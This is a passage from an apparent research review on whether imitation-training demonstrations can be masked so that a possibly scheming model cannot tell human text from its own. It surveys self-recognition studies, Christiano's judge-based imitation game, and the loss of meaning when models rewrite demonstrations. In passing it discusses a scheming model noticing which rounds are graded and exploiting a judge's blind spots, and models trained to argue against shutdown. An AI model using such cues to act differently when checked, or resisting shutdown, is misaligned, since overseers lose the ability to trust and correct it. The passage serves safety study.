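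Surprise is at least part of the cause. When G. and Lindsey added a single unlikely word to a text, entropy rose at the next position. Artificially strengthening the model's internal representation of surprise had the same effect.

The gap grew with model size, from essentially zero at about two billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. None of these models was near the frontier even when the study appeared, so the size of the gap in today's best models is unknown, though the trend suggests it is larger.

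OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has public copies from each stage of its training, which made it possible to see when the gap appears:

| Stage | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Only where the text stands in the assistant's turn |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation) | In every format |
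| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | In every format, by a wider margin |

The second row is awkward for imitation training because OLMo-3 developed a sense of what its own text is like without ever being trained on it. G. and Lindsey have no full explanation for this.

Two further experiments bear on masking. In one, all five models wrote in the same persona, either a pirate or a scientist. Each still had its lowest entropy on its own text, so sharing a persona did not remove the signature. The other showed that a model's own words can be unexpected in a different context. G. and Lindsey took the opening Llama would write when asked to describe haggis, "Haggis is", and put it after a request to think of any food. The rest of the answer then had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the haggis question. This happened with all eight topics they tried. The assistant-trained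 model tends to settle on a topic before its first word, and an opening on another topic conflicts with that plan. If a model was about to recommend a wear gauge, a mechanic's advice to measure 12 links with a ruler could be just as unexpected, even in flawless Claude prose.

Llama could also recognise when it had not written the opening of its answer, but in a different way. G. and Lindsey replaced the model's stored representation of the general question with that of the matching specific one, so that the opening "Haggis is" fitted the question the model appeared to have been asked. In five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was initially between 56% and 99%, and it fell below 1% in four of them and to 16% in the fifth. The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer, just before the verdict. The part of the replacement that concerned entropy and surprise made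 no difference.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 similarly checks its output against its earlier intentions. When a word such as "bread" was forced into its reply, Claude usually called it an accident, but it often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also planted a representation of bread in its earlier processing. Asking a trained model whether it recognises the human demonstrations is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its predictions on them. The model could claim human text as its own and still continue it quite differently from text it had written.

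### Text written by people

A follow-up to the entropy study did include human writing. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 20 of its own short news summaries and 20 by people. On average, the model put the probability that it had written a summary at 85% for its own and 16% for the human ones. It made this distinction from summaries only a sentence or so long, far shorter than the 200-word chunks that Greenblatt and Roger suggest, but the sample was small.

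The model also denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it can predict almost perfectly, so it doesn't simply identify all predictable text as its own. It recognised 89% of the summaries it had written as a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. It seems to recognise the style of its usual assistant character. It might mistake a person's writing in that style for its own, but G. didn't test this.

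*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of 8,192 news articles with human ones. For Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries tended to be less surprising than the model's own, so a test that treats low surprise as a sign of the model's own writing would tend to get the two backwards. The paper used average surprise only as a simple baseline, and this result is a good reason not to use that measure alone to certify that masking has worked.

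Researchers still disagree about how well language models recognise their own writing (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026). The main negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models of that year to identify the author of texts that the same ten had written. Given the list of candidates, the models were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing, and up to 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. When asked only whether a text was their own, most did worse than a program that always says no.

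This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. Bai and colleagues used no human text, and telling ten assistants apart is harder than telling an assistant from a person. Their models also had reasons to answer "no" that had little to do with recognition. GPT-5, for example, reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship unless it was certain.

Newer models are much better at distinguishing human from AI authorship, the task that matters more for masking. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written each text's prose, and which had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of the texts, GPT-5.2 for 59% and the best models of late 2026 for 91%. Naming the exact model remains hard. Claude Fable 5.2 almost always recognised the company behind texts by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google models, but identified the exact model for only one of 1,792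 texts by models released in 2026.

Greenblatt and Roger's proposal requires the model to be unable to distinguish its own text from its predecessor's. These results are some evidence that it would struggle to do so, at least when judging a finished text without access to its own earlier predictions. The proposal also requires the model to be unable to distinguish a stretch of human text from its own, but the evidence suggests that it can.

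Rewording human text with a model removes only part of the difference between it and model-written text. Desai and colleagues' test included texts whose ideas came from a person but which a model had written up, rewritten or polished. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as a model's in 81% of these texts and attributed the ideas to a person in 99%.

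## Christiano's imitation game and the style guides given to human writers

Rewording a finished demonstration doesn't change how the person did the task, which can also reveal that they are human. Paul Christiano proposed that people choose a method the AI could manage too, with an AI judge to tell them when they still looked human. He wanted to make people easier to imitate, not to hide anything from a scheming model, but a demonstrator who became good at this would lose much of their signature. Companies that hire people to write training data also coach them in style, though they do it to improve quality.

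### The robot that copies best by failing

Christiano described the underlying problem in *Against mimicry*. The safety argument for imitation holds only if the copy is nearly perfect, but a machine can be far better than people at some things and still unable to match them at others.

In Christiano's example, a person stacking blocks succeeds in about three seconds on 95% of trials, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because it then matches the person on 5% of trials, while always succeeding slowly would never match them.

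Total variation distance gives a similar result. It is 1 if the robot always succeeds slowly and 0.95 if it always fails. It is also 0.95 if the robot fails on only 5% of trials, so a robot minimizing this distance would fail on at least 5% of trials and could fail on all of them. The person wants a slow, successful stack, which never occurs in the demonstrations.

The same could happen with text. Suppose the mechanic from the bicycle example gives precise measurements in 19 answers out of 20 and writes "I've no idea" in the other. A model that can't get the measurements right might look most like the mechanic by always writing "I've no idea".

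### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano has the person adapt as well. The idea extends generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one network produces samples, another tries to distinguish them from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. In Christiano's version, the real data comes from a person who cooperates. The players are Hugh, who is human, Arthur, the AI that should learn the task, and Eva, an AI that acts as judge. They play repeated rounds:

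1. Hugh does the task. He must succeed, but he chooses a way of succeeding that he hopes Eva will mistake for Arthur's.
2. Arthur attempts the same task. It knows nothing about what counts as success and only tries to pass for Hugh.
3. Eva guesses which attempt is whose.
4. All three adjust, and the game continues until one of them is stuck.

Christiano assumes that Eva can at least learn to distinguish success from failure. Since Hugh always succeeds, any failure identifies Arthur. If Eva ends up unable to tell them apart, Arthur must be succeeding too. The game can also end badly, with Hugh unable to succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur unable to look like Hugh.

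This solves the problem with the blocks. Hugh slows down to ten seconds and never lets the pile fall, so Arthur can match him only by stacking slowly and successfully.

Christiano expected the game to be fairly safe because it doesn't reward Arthur for results in the outside world. Hugh alone decides how to do the task, and he is very unlikely to choose something catastrophic. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to Arthur, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it. The game also fits Greenblatt and Roger's condition that people should change their behaviour only in harmless ways, since Hugh can refuse any method he considers unacceptable.

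Playing every round in full would take a lot of labour, so Christiano also described a version for everyday use. Arthur chooses an action, and most of the time the system simply carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another system flags a possible mistake, the system pauses before acting. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's action, consults Eva and produces his own action. Eva then guesses which action is Hugh's. Eva gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and Arthur's score is the reverse.

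This version makes scheming harder. Arthur never has to continue Hugh's text and finishes its answer before the random check, so it can't tell from the text whether the round will count. But Arthur now learns from a score, as in reinforcement learning, and could score well by exploiting Eva's blind spots. Christiano noted that experience with adversarial networks had already shown that the two AIs need to be kept roughly equal in ability.

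### Why the result can be weaker than either player

Arthur can learn from the game only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which is roughly what both can do in the same way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, moving is not in the intersection.

The precise definition is relative to Eva. Suppose Eva divides all the ways of achieving a task X into a set H, which it attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can achieve X if Eva can't learn any division for which both of these hold:

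- Hugh can't learn to achieve X by a method in A.
- Arthur can't learn to achieve X by a method in H.

In the example, Eva can put walking in H and crawling in A. Neither player can cross over, so training fails.

The restriction applies at every level of a task. A ten-step job needs a shared method for each step, so the intersection can be much weaker than either player. The mechanic could replace "I measured the chain" with instructions for the rider to measure it, which a language model could also write. But if the mechanic finds faults by listening to the gears, there may be no shared method, and the demonstrations would have to leave out that skill.

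A better judge makes the intersection smaller still, because it can learn distinctions that a weaker judge would miss. Developers who check their masking with a stronger classifier therefore leave demonstrators fewer ways to do the task, but if they use a weaker one, the trained model may detect differences that the classifier missed. Christiano hoped to recover the lost ability by bootstrapping, in which people use already trained AI systems to produce better demonstrations for the next system. He was less sure that this would work here than in simpler schemes.

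Hugh also has to understand how Eva recognizes his writing. Christiano suggested three ways to help him do this: detailed feedback that lets him learn by trial and error, a judge whose workings people can inspect, or a judge that explains its decisions. Avoiding misspellings is manageable, but it is much harder to fix text that is slightly too unpredictable overall when no particular word is responsible. Christiano expected that Hugh might need extensive help from AI assistants, which could leave their own stylistic traces in his writing.

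### What developers have asked of writers

Real demonstrators get much simpler guidance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote most of the demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They had to infer what the user wanted, skip prompts that were very unclear and put helpfulness first.

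In the published excerpts from its instructions for rating answers, OpenAI asks for clear language and discourages rambling. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This steers writers towards a particular voice, but none of the criteria concerns whether an answer sounds human.

The screening doesn't seem to have made the contractors unusually alike. When they ranked answers, they agreed 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test. These figures measure agreement about which answers are better, and the contractors' own writing may have varied more or less.

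In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went much further towards a single style. They fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples and wanted every answer to sound like a helpful AI assistant. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model. Most of the other answers came from public websites. Software filtered the ones from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, removing any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, mentioned other answers, or were written in the first person.

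The mechanic's advice would fail on length alone. The ban on the first person would also rule out "If it's a hub gear I've no idea, never had one apart", the only sentence that shows where the mechanic's knowledge ends. A rule about pronouns can therefore unintentionally remove part of a competence profile.

Zhou and colleagues called it "laborious" to write even 200 varied answers in one style. In a separate test, they trained smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with and without the filters. Filtering raised the average helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale, but the filters selected for quality as well as style, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from style.

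Later that year, Hugging Face's *No Robots* offered 10,000 human-written examples modelled on InstructGPT's. The name means that no GPT model generated the data. The dataset's public description leaves the entry on the annotation process blank, so it doesn't show what style the writers had to follow. In its only example, a user asks about the "Libary of Alexandria" and a chatbot answers with a stutter, as its instructions require. So at least some slips survived, although this one is in a question, not in an answer the model would learn to write.

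Other companies rule out such slips from the start. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, tells its contractors in *Example RLHF guidelines* to write prompts clearly and concisely, with correct spelling and grammar. That removes one of the easiest signatures to spot, but again only from the prompts.

### How uniform human and model answers are

In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) measured how much style varies in such data. They distinguished linguistic form, such as function words, punctuation, sentence structure and layout, from "instructional surprisal", or how unexpected an answer's content is given the question. For example, when asked for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably suggests a standard one, while a person might suggest Stooge sort, which is famously slow.

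They compared three answers to each question: a person's answer, a model's rewrite of it, and an answer the model wrote without seeing the person's. The table gives their results for 407 questions from LIMA's training set, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model. A perplexity of 4 means that a language model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The spread is the standard deviation.

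| Author of the answer | Mean perplexity | Spread of perplexity | Mean words per sentence | Spread of sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.42 | 1.53 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| Person, rewritten by model | 4.02 | 1.52 | 26.5 | 21.4 |
| Model | 2.51 | 0.64 | 24.9 | 17.0 |

Rewriting brought sentence length most of the way to the model's but hardly changed perplexity. This suggests that the unexpected content of the human answers survived the change of wording, but Li and colleagues had deliberately dropped questions where rewriting changed perplexity too much, leaving 407 of LIMA's 1,000. On the full set, rewriting reduced the spread of perplexity from 8.0 to 5.9. Even LIMA's carefully chosen human answers varied more than model-written ones on most measures, so a style guide alone is unlikely to make people's writing as uniform as a model's. The models date from 2023, and the gap may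 be larger or smaller for newer ones.

Models also appeared to learn better from the more uniform data. A small Llama model beat GPT-4 in 1.9% of comparisons after training on the human answers, 3.6% after training on the rewritten answers, and 5.7% after training on the model's own. But another language model judged these comparisons, and Hugging Face warns that such judges tend to favour models trained on GPT output.

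Programming tests avoid this bias because the code either works or doesn't. After training on 944 examples, a model solved 26.6% of problems on the first attempt if people had written the training answers, 29.8% if GPT-3.5 had rewritten those answers, and 31.0% if GPT-3.5 had written its own. With about 10,000 examples, human and rewritten answers both gave 31.7%, even though the rewritten ones were still far more uniform in their wording, and GPT-3.5's own answers gave 35.1%. This makes it doubtful that uniform wording by itself helps much once there is enough data.

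Li and colleagues then trained a program to pick out consistent examples from existing data. It learned to rank a model's own answers above rewritten ones, and rewritten ones above human ones, provided they were good enough. In effect, it picks the human answers that look most like a model's, without changing them. Greenblatt and Roger similarly suggested selecting the human answers that are easiest to imitate.

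The program's top tenth of 10,000 human-written examples had a perplexity spread of 39.6, compared with 65.7 for the full set, and were just as helpful on average. In programming data, the top eighth became more uniform in wording but slightly more varied in perplexity. Selection often improved the trained models too. A model trained on 2,500 examples chosen from 320,000 human and model-written answers did slightly better against GPT-4 than one trained on all of them (4.1% compared with 3.9%), and 5,000 examples gave 5.6%. The chosen answers used a somewhat narrower range of words. The program may also reject a method that only one writer in a hundred would have thought of, because it learned from examples in which the predictable answer ranked highest.

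None of this shows that selection hides authorship, and greater uniformity can make a signature stronger. Suppose that people average 20 words per sentence and a model averages 25, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The best classifier that uses only sentence length is right 60% of the time, so d is 0.20. If a style guide reduces both standard deviations to 2.5 without changing the averages, accuracy rises to 84% and d to 0.68.

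In practice the averages would probably move, because the trained model learns from the guided answers, and a narrow style is easier to copy than the habits of 40 different people. To find out which effect is larger, developers would have to train the model and then test whether a classifier can distinguish its answers from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues measured variation within each kind of data but didn't run that test.

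### Writers who quietly use AI

A hired writer's text can sound like a model's because the writer used one. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West gave an early estimate of how common this was. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise scientific abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier, they estimated that 33–46% of these workers had used a language model.

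A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), found a rate of about a third on another platform, Prolific, and tested ways to reduce it. Asking people directly not to use a model and showing them the text as an image, which prevented copying, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A gentler request to use their own words made almost no difference. Summaries that the classifier attributed to models were more alike than human ones but kept more of the important keywords (40% against 31%). People who had been told not to use a model also kept fewer keywords. Insisting on human work may therefore reduce quality somewhat, at least on tasks that suit models as well as summarization does.

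The experiments date from 2023, but the problem has lasted. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. This figure counts researchers, so it can't be compared with the earlier rates, and some of the other 56 may have missed AI use. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

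Some professional contractors also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several people for this. The contractors mostly rated and criticised ChatGPT's answers, so the report doesn't show how often people use AI to write demonstrations. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose. This is a more basic problem for imitation, because a model that copies people is only as safe as the people it copies.

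Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive words, frequent dashes and very fast work. One internal document forbids them to explain their suspicions to contractors because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". For the same reason, Hugh in Christiano's game needs to know exactly what the judge looks for. Contractors trained to write like a model would make reviewers suspicious even when they had done all the work themselves, and the reviewers would lose their best clues to who had cheated.

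Hidden AI use can also make masking look more successful than it is. Suppose a share s of the supposedly human answers comes from a model that writes exactly like the trained model. The measured distance between the two sources then falls from d to (1 − s)d. If d is 0.9 and a third of the answers are fake, the measured distance is 0.6, and the best possible accuracy in telling the sources apart drops from 95% to 80%. The remaining human answers are as recognisable as before, and the fake ones lack the human judgement that made imitation attractive.

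Developers who want to rule this out need evidence that doesn't depend on style, such as a record of how each answer was produced. In the Prolific study, the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to a model when the worker had pasted in text, but only 9% when they hadn't. Developers would have to keep such records out of the training data, since a log of human typing would identify its author.

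## What is lost when a language model rewrites human text

Instead of coaching demonstrators, developers can have a language model rephrase the demonstrators' writing. This is cheap and removes typos and odd phrasing in one pass, but it may also remove something the demonstrator meant.

### Twelve ways to polish a text

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured how ordinary polishing changes a text. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT came out. The twelve prompts asked for everyday help, such as rephrasing a text, fixing its grammar or making it more concise, and none asked the models to hide anything about the writer.

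To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They computed the cosine similarity between each original and its rewrite, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also rated 20 of the Reddit pairs and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3, though a 3 allowed minor differences.

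They also gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, such as the share of distinct words and the distance between grammatically linked words. For the two prompts in the main results, the variance of this score fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and source. The paper puts the statistically significant falls at 21–50%, although one works out at 18%. The largest fall came when Llama rephrased Reddit stories. But when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. So rewriting usually makes texts more alike, but developers would have to check this for their own model and prompt.

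### How the writer can disappear while the meaning stays

In a second experiment, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits they knew from other sources. These included student essays with personality questionnaires, Facebook posts with questionnaires on moral values, and speeches by members of the US Congress. They trained classifiers to guess the traits from the original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. The F1 scores below combine the share of a classifier's guesses that are right with the share of each group's members that it finds. The last column is calculated from the other three.

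| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The drop in score is only five to nine points, but the classifiers were not far above chance before rewriting. After rewriting, they also more often mistook writers for older people, men or Democrats, and rated most kinds of empathy lower, which suggests that the rewriting models add traits as well as remove them.

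A little geometry shows how this fits with similarity scores above 0.95. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of two parts at right angles, T for the content and P for the writer's manner, and that P is 30% as long as T. If a rewrite keeps T and deletes P completely, the cosine similarity is

|T| / √(|T|² + |P|²) = 1 / √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.958

The rewrite passes the 0.95 threshold even though none of the writer's style remains. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the score still mostly reflects the subject matter, which takes up most of the text, so losing any small component barely lowers it.

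It's less certain that the information about the writers is gone. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so part of the drop may come from the change in style rather than from lost information. A classifier trained on rewritten texts might do better, which matters for masking because the model would learn from rewritten demonstrations throughout its training.

A third analysis avoids this problem by counting words in the rewritten texts directly, and its results are mixed. In the originals, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, and rewriting shrank that difference by about two thirds. The link between such words and neuroticism did not weaken. Sourati and colleagues also count the link between pronouns and extraversion as lost, but that correlation barely changed, from 0.064 to 0.055.

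### A doubt that mattered

Developers who want good bicycle advice may not care whether the mechanic's age still shows. They should care if rewriting changes how the mechanic deals with a problem. Suppose someone writes that the front of their bicycle clicks when they brake. The mechanic answers:

> Cable tapping the frame, nearly always. Bit of tape. Hang on, only when you brake? Then I don't like it. Could be a loose headset, could be a crack in the head tube, and I can't tell which from here. Don't ride it till someone's looked.

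(The head tube is the short tube at the front of the frame, and the headset is the set of bearings inside it.) A rewriting model turns this into:

> A clicking noise at the front of a bicycle usually comes from a cable tapping the frame, which a piece of tape can fix. If the noise occurs only under braking, other possible causes include a loose headset or a crack in the head tube. A professional inspection may be worthwhile.

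The rewrite keeps every cause and would probably get a high similarity score. But the mechanic told the rider not to ride because they couldn't rule out a crack. The rewrite leaves out both the instruction and the doubt, so the rider will probably use the tape.

The rewrite also changes the order of the reasoning. In the original, "Hang on" marks the point where the mechanic notices a detail that doesn't fit and abandons the first guess. A model trained on the original can learn to revise a hasty answer. The rewrite removes this change of mind and presents the three causes as if the writer had known them all from the start. It also weakens "Don't ride it" to a mild suggestion at the end of a list.

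Unfortunately, "Hang on" is also the kind of phrase that suggests a human wrote the answer. Some hesitations can be removed safely. In the mechanic's earlier answer about a slipping chain, the question after "Actually first thing" could move to the top without harm. But only someone who knows bicycles can tell which hesitations matter, and the rewriting model was used to avoid having an expert check every answer.

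### How often rewriting changes a claim

Language models often remove doubt when they rewrite real text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. The judging model agreed with the consensus of 129 human annotators more closely than the average annotator did, although the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

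Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific findings and 24–38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a scan finding, and Qwen3 8B stated it as the cause. Rates were lower when models rewrote whole documents, at 15–25% of the claims in research abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in radiology reports, but Belem and colleagues had not checked their judge against human judgments for whole documents.

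Repeated paraphrasing did further damage in the medical texts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five. In the scientific texts, most of the damage came with the first pass. Larger models did not reliably prevent these errors. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed 27% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29% for Haiku. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing reduced changes to the scientific findings from 51% to 40%. The remaining errors overstated and understated certainty about equally often. The average certainty of a set of demonstrations would therefore stay about the same, but 40% of the sentences would still misstate how sure the demonstrator was.

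Light editing can do similar harm. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students revised 86 essays from 2021 on self-driving cars with how three models revised them, using the same expert comments. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%, while the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

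Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings, but concluded that models alter meaning, while Sourati and colleagues concluded that models preserve it. The studies used different texts and models, and they also measured different things. Sourati and colleagues measured how far each text moved. Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at the direction, and found that the students' revisions moved in many directions while nearly all the models' revisions moved in the same one. A text that moves only a little still counts as similar to its original, even if all the other texts move the same way.

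Repeated, much heavier edits can severely damage a document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville had models make a change to a document and then undo it, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. The three best of the 19 models they tested had corrupted 3–6% of the content after two such edits and about 25% on average after 20. Rephrasing a paragraph is much easier than reorganising a ledger, so these numbers don't carry over to a single rewrite, but they are a reason to avoid running demonstrations through a long chain of edits.

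Laban and colleagues also built a separate similarity score for each of 52 kinds of document, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe would count heavily. General-purpose similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these scores. Developers who use such a measure to approve rewritten demonstrations would therefore miss many small but important changes.

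A judge model can miss a change that it would have caught if the rest of the passage had not been reworded. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "some streams" to "all streams". The judges received either the passage with only that change or a version in which Gemma 4 31B had also reworded the other sentences. They should have rejected both versions. The table gives the share they wrongly approved.

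| Judge | Only the planted change | Other sentences reworded | Reworded, judge has a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it and labelled it minor when other sentences were also reworded. The checklist required the judges to compare qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causal claims. Using a checklist takes almost no effort, so developers who rewrite demonstrations have little reason not to. However, Kaliutau didn't test how many faithful paraphrases would be rejected with it. The checklist also covers only a text's claims, so a rewrite could remove the mechanic's change of mind, which isn't a claim, and still pass every item.

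### The harm an unfamiliar style can do

Leaving demonstrations unchanged also has a drawback, because training on an unfamiliar style can make a model perform worse. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) found in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* that models often learn reasoning tasks better from model-written answers than from human ones. Part of the reason was that the model assigned higher probability to the model-written answers before training. Training on these answers also helped the model maintain its performance on other reasoning tasks.

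Most of the experiments from 2026 use another model, rather than a person, as the teacher. They show that an unfamiliar style can do harm, but human writing might be more or less harmful.

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen3-8B's programming by training it on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, a model that is better at programming. The table shows Qwen's score on OJBench, a set of competition problems, after different kinds of training.

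| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.8% |
| Teacher writes everything | 8.7% |
| Qwen writes everything, after seeing the teacher's answer | 14.2% |
| Teacher writes the problem-solving steps, Qwen the phrases between them and the final answer | 25.4% |

Training Qwen on the better programmer's solutions halved its score, while training it on the same programmer's ideas joined by Qwen's own phrases raised it by more than a third. The score still fell in the third row, which is the closest to having a trained model rewrite a demonstration in its own words. Familiar wording evidently isn't enough if the rewriting loses what made the programmer's solution good.

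Other experiments from 2026 suggest that most of the loss comes from making a model reason in an unfamiliar style. Researchers trained models on answers to everyday chat questions written by another model, the teacher, then tested them on unrelated subjects. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely moved, but some models became much worse at multi-step mathematics. This happened even when the teacher was the stronger model, so copying a weaker model doesn't explain the decline. Training on lists of numbers from the teacher did far less harm than training on its chat answers, although the numbers were harder for the models to predict, which suggests that unpredictability alone isn't the cause. Beginning a trained model's answer with a few words from its earlier version improved the result.

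The speed of recovery fits the same explanation, though none of this evidence is strong by itself. A little training on the model's own old chat answers usually restored most of its mathematical ability, and those answers could hardly have retaught it mathematics from scratch. In *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up on removing hidden bad behaviour, the best results came after only ten training steps, or 320 examples.

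De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, come closest to measuring what is lost in rewriting. To teach Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare, they had GPT-4.1 draft each answer, then had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen rewrite it to make the reasons more explicit. Qwen kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, when trained on its own rewrites than on GPT-4.1's, but it showed less concern for animals. The same thing happened when they taught it to argue against being shut down.

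Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved accuracy about as well as the small model's own, while rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 reduced it. The rewriter's closeness to the trained model's style seems to matter more than its ability. This would be expected if rewriting a demonstration towards the trained model's habits preserves capability but makes imitation less faithful. However, the strength of one trait is a crude measure of fidelity, and a model as small as Qwen3.5-4B may have written the reasons less persuasively.

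There is some evidence that rewriting human answers doesn't hurt a model's scores on ordinary tests. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), four models trained on rewritten versions of LIMA's 1,000 answers generally did as well as or better than models trained on the originals. The seven tests covered knowledge, common sense and following instructions. A model could do well on all of them and still never admit that it can't tell something from the information it has.

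Developers who worry only about capability have other options. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a larger Qwen model on Claude's answers to make it less inclined to harmful self-interested actions, and its GPQA accuracy fell. When they mixed in Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions, most of the accuracy returned and the good behaviour stayed. When they added those answers only afterwards, the accuracy returned but the good behaviour faded. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model less at each training step can prevent much of the capability loss. This agrees with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal), which found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's output from its original output.

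These remedies leave the demonstrations unchanged, which preserves the mechanic's doubt but also every sign that a person wrote them. Mixing in the model's own answers is also awkward if the developers suspect the model of scheming, because they would be training it on text they don't trust.

Huang and colleagues kept the expert's content in each demonstration and let the trained model supply the phrases in between, but this method can also lose meaning. They class words such as "wait" and "but" as style, on the grounds that these don't help to solve the problem. By that rule, the trained model would replace "Hang on", which the mechanic's warning depends on.

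## The marks that a rewriting model adds

When a model rewrites a mechanic's demonstration about a bicycle, the content comes from the mechanic, but the wording depends on the model's training and instructions. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a rewriting model can pass on its own traits through accurate paraphrases, and that it leaves a mark even when it tries to write like another model.

### Paraphrases from a model that loves dolphins

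*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up one of the teacher's traits, even if the output is unrelated to that trait. In the main example, the teacher favoured owls but wrote only sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers became much more likely to name the owl as their favourite animal.

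Number sequences are a long way from bicycle advice. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested paraphrases instead:

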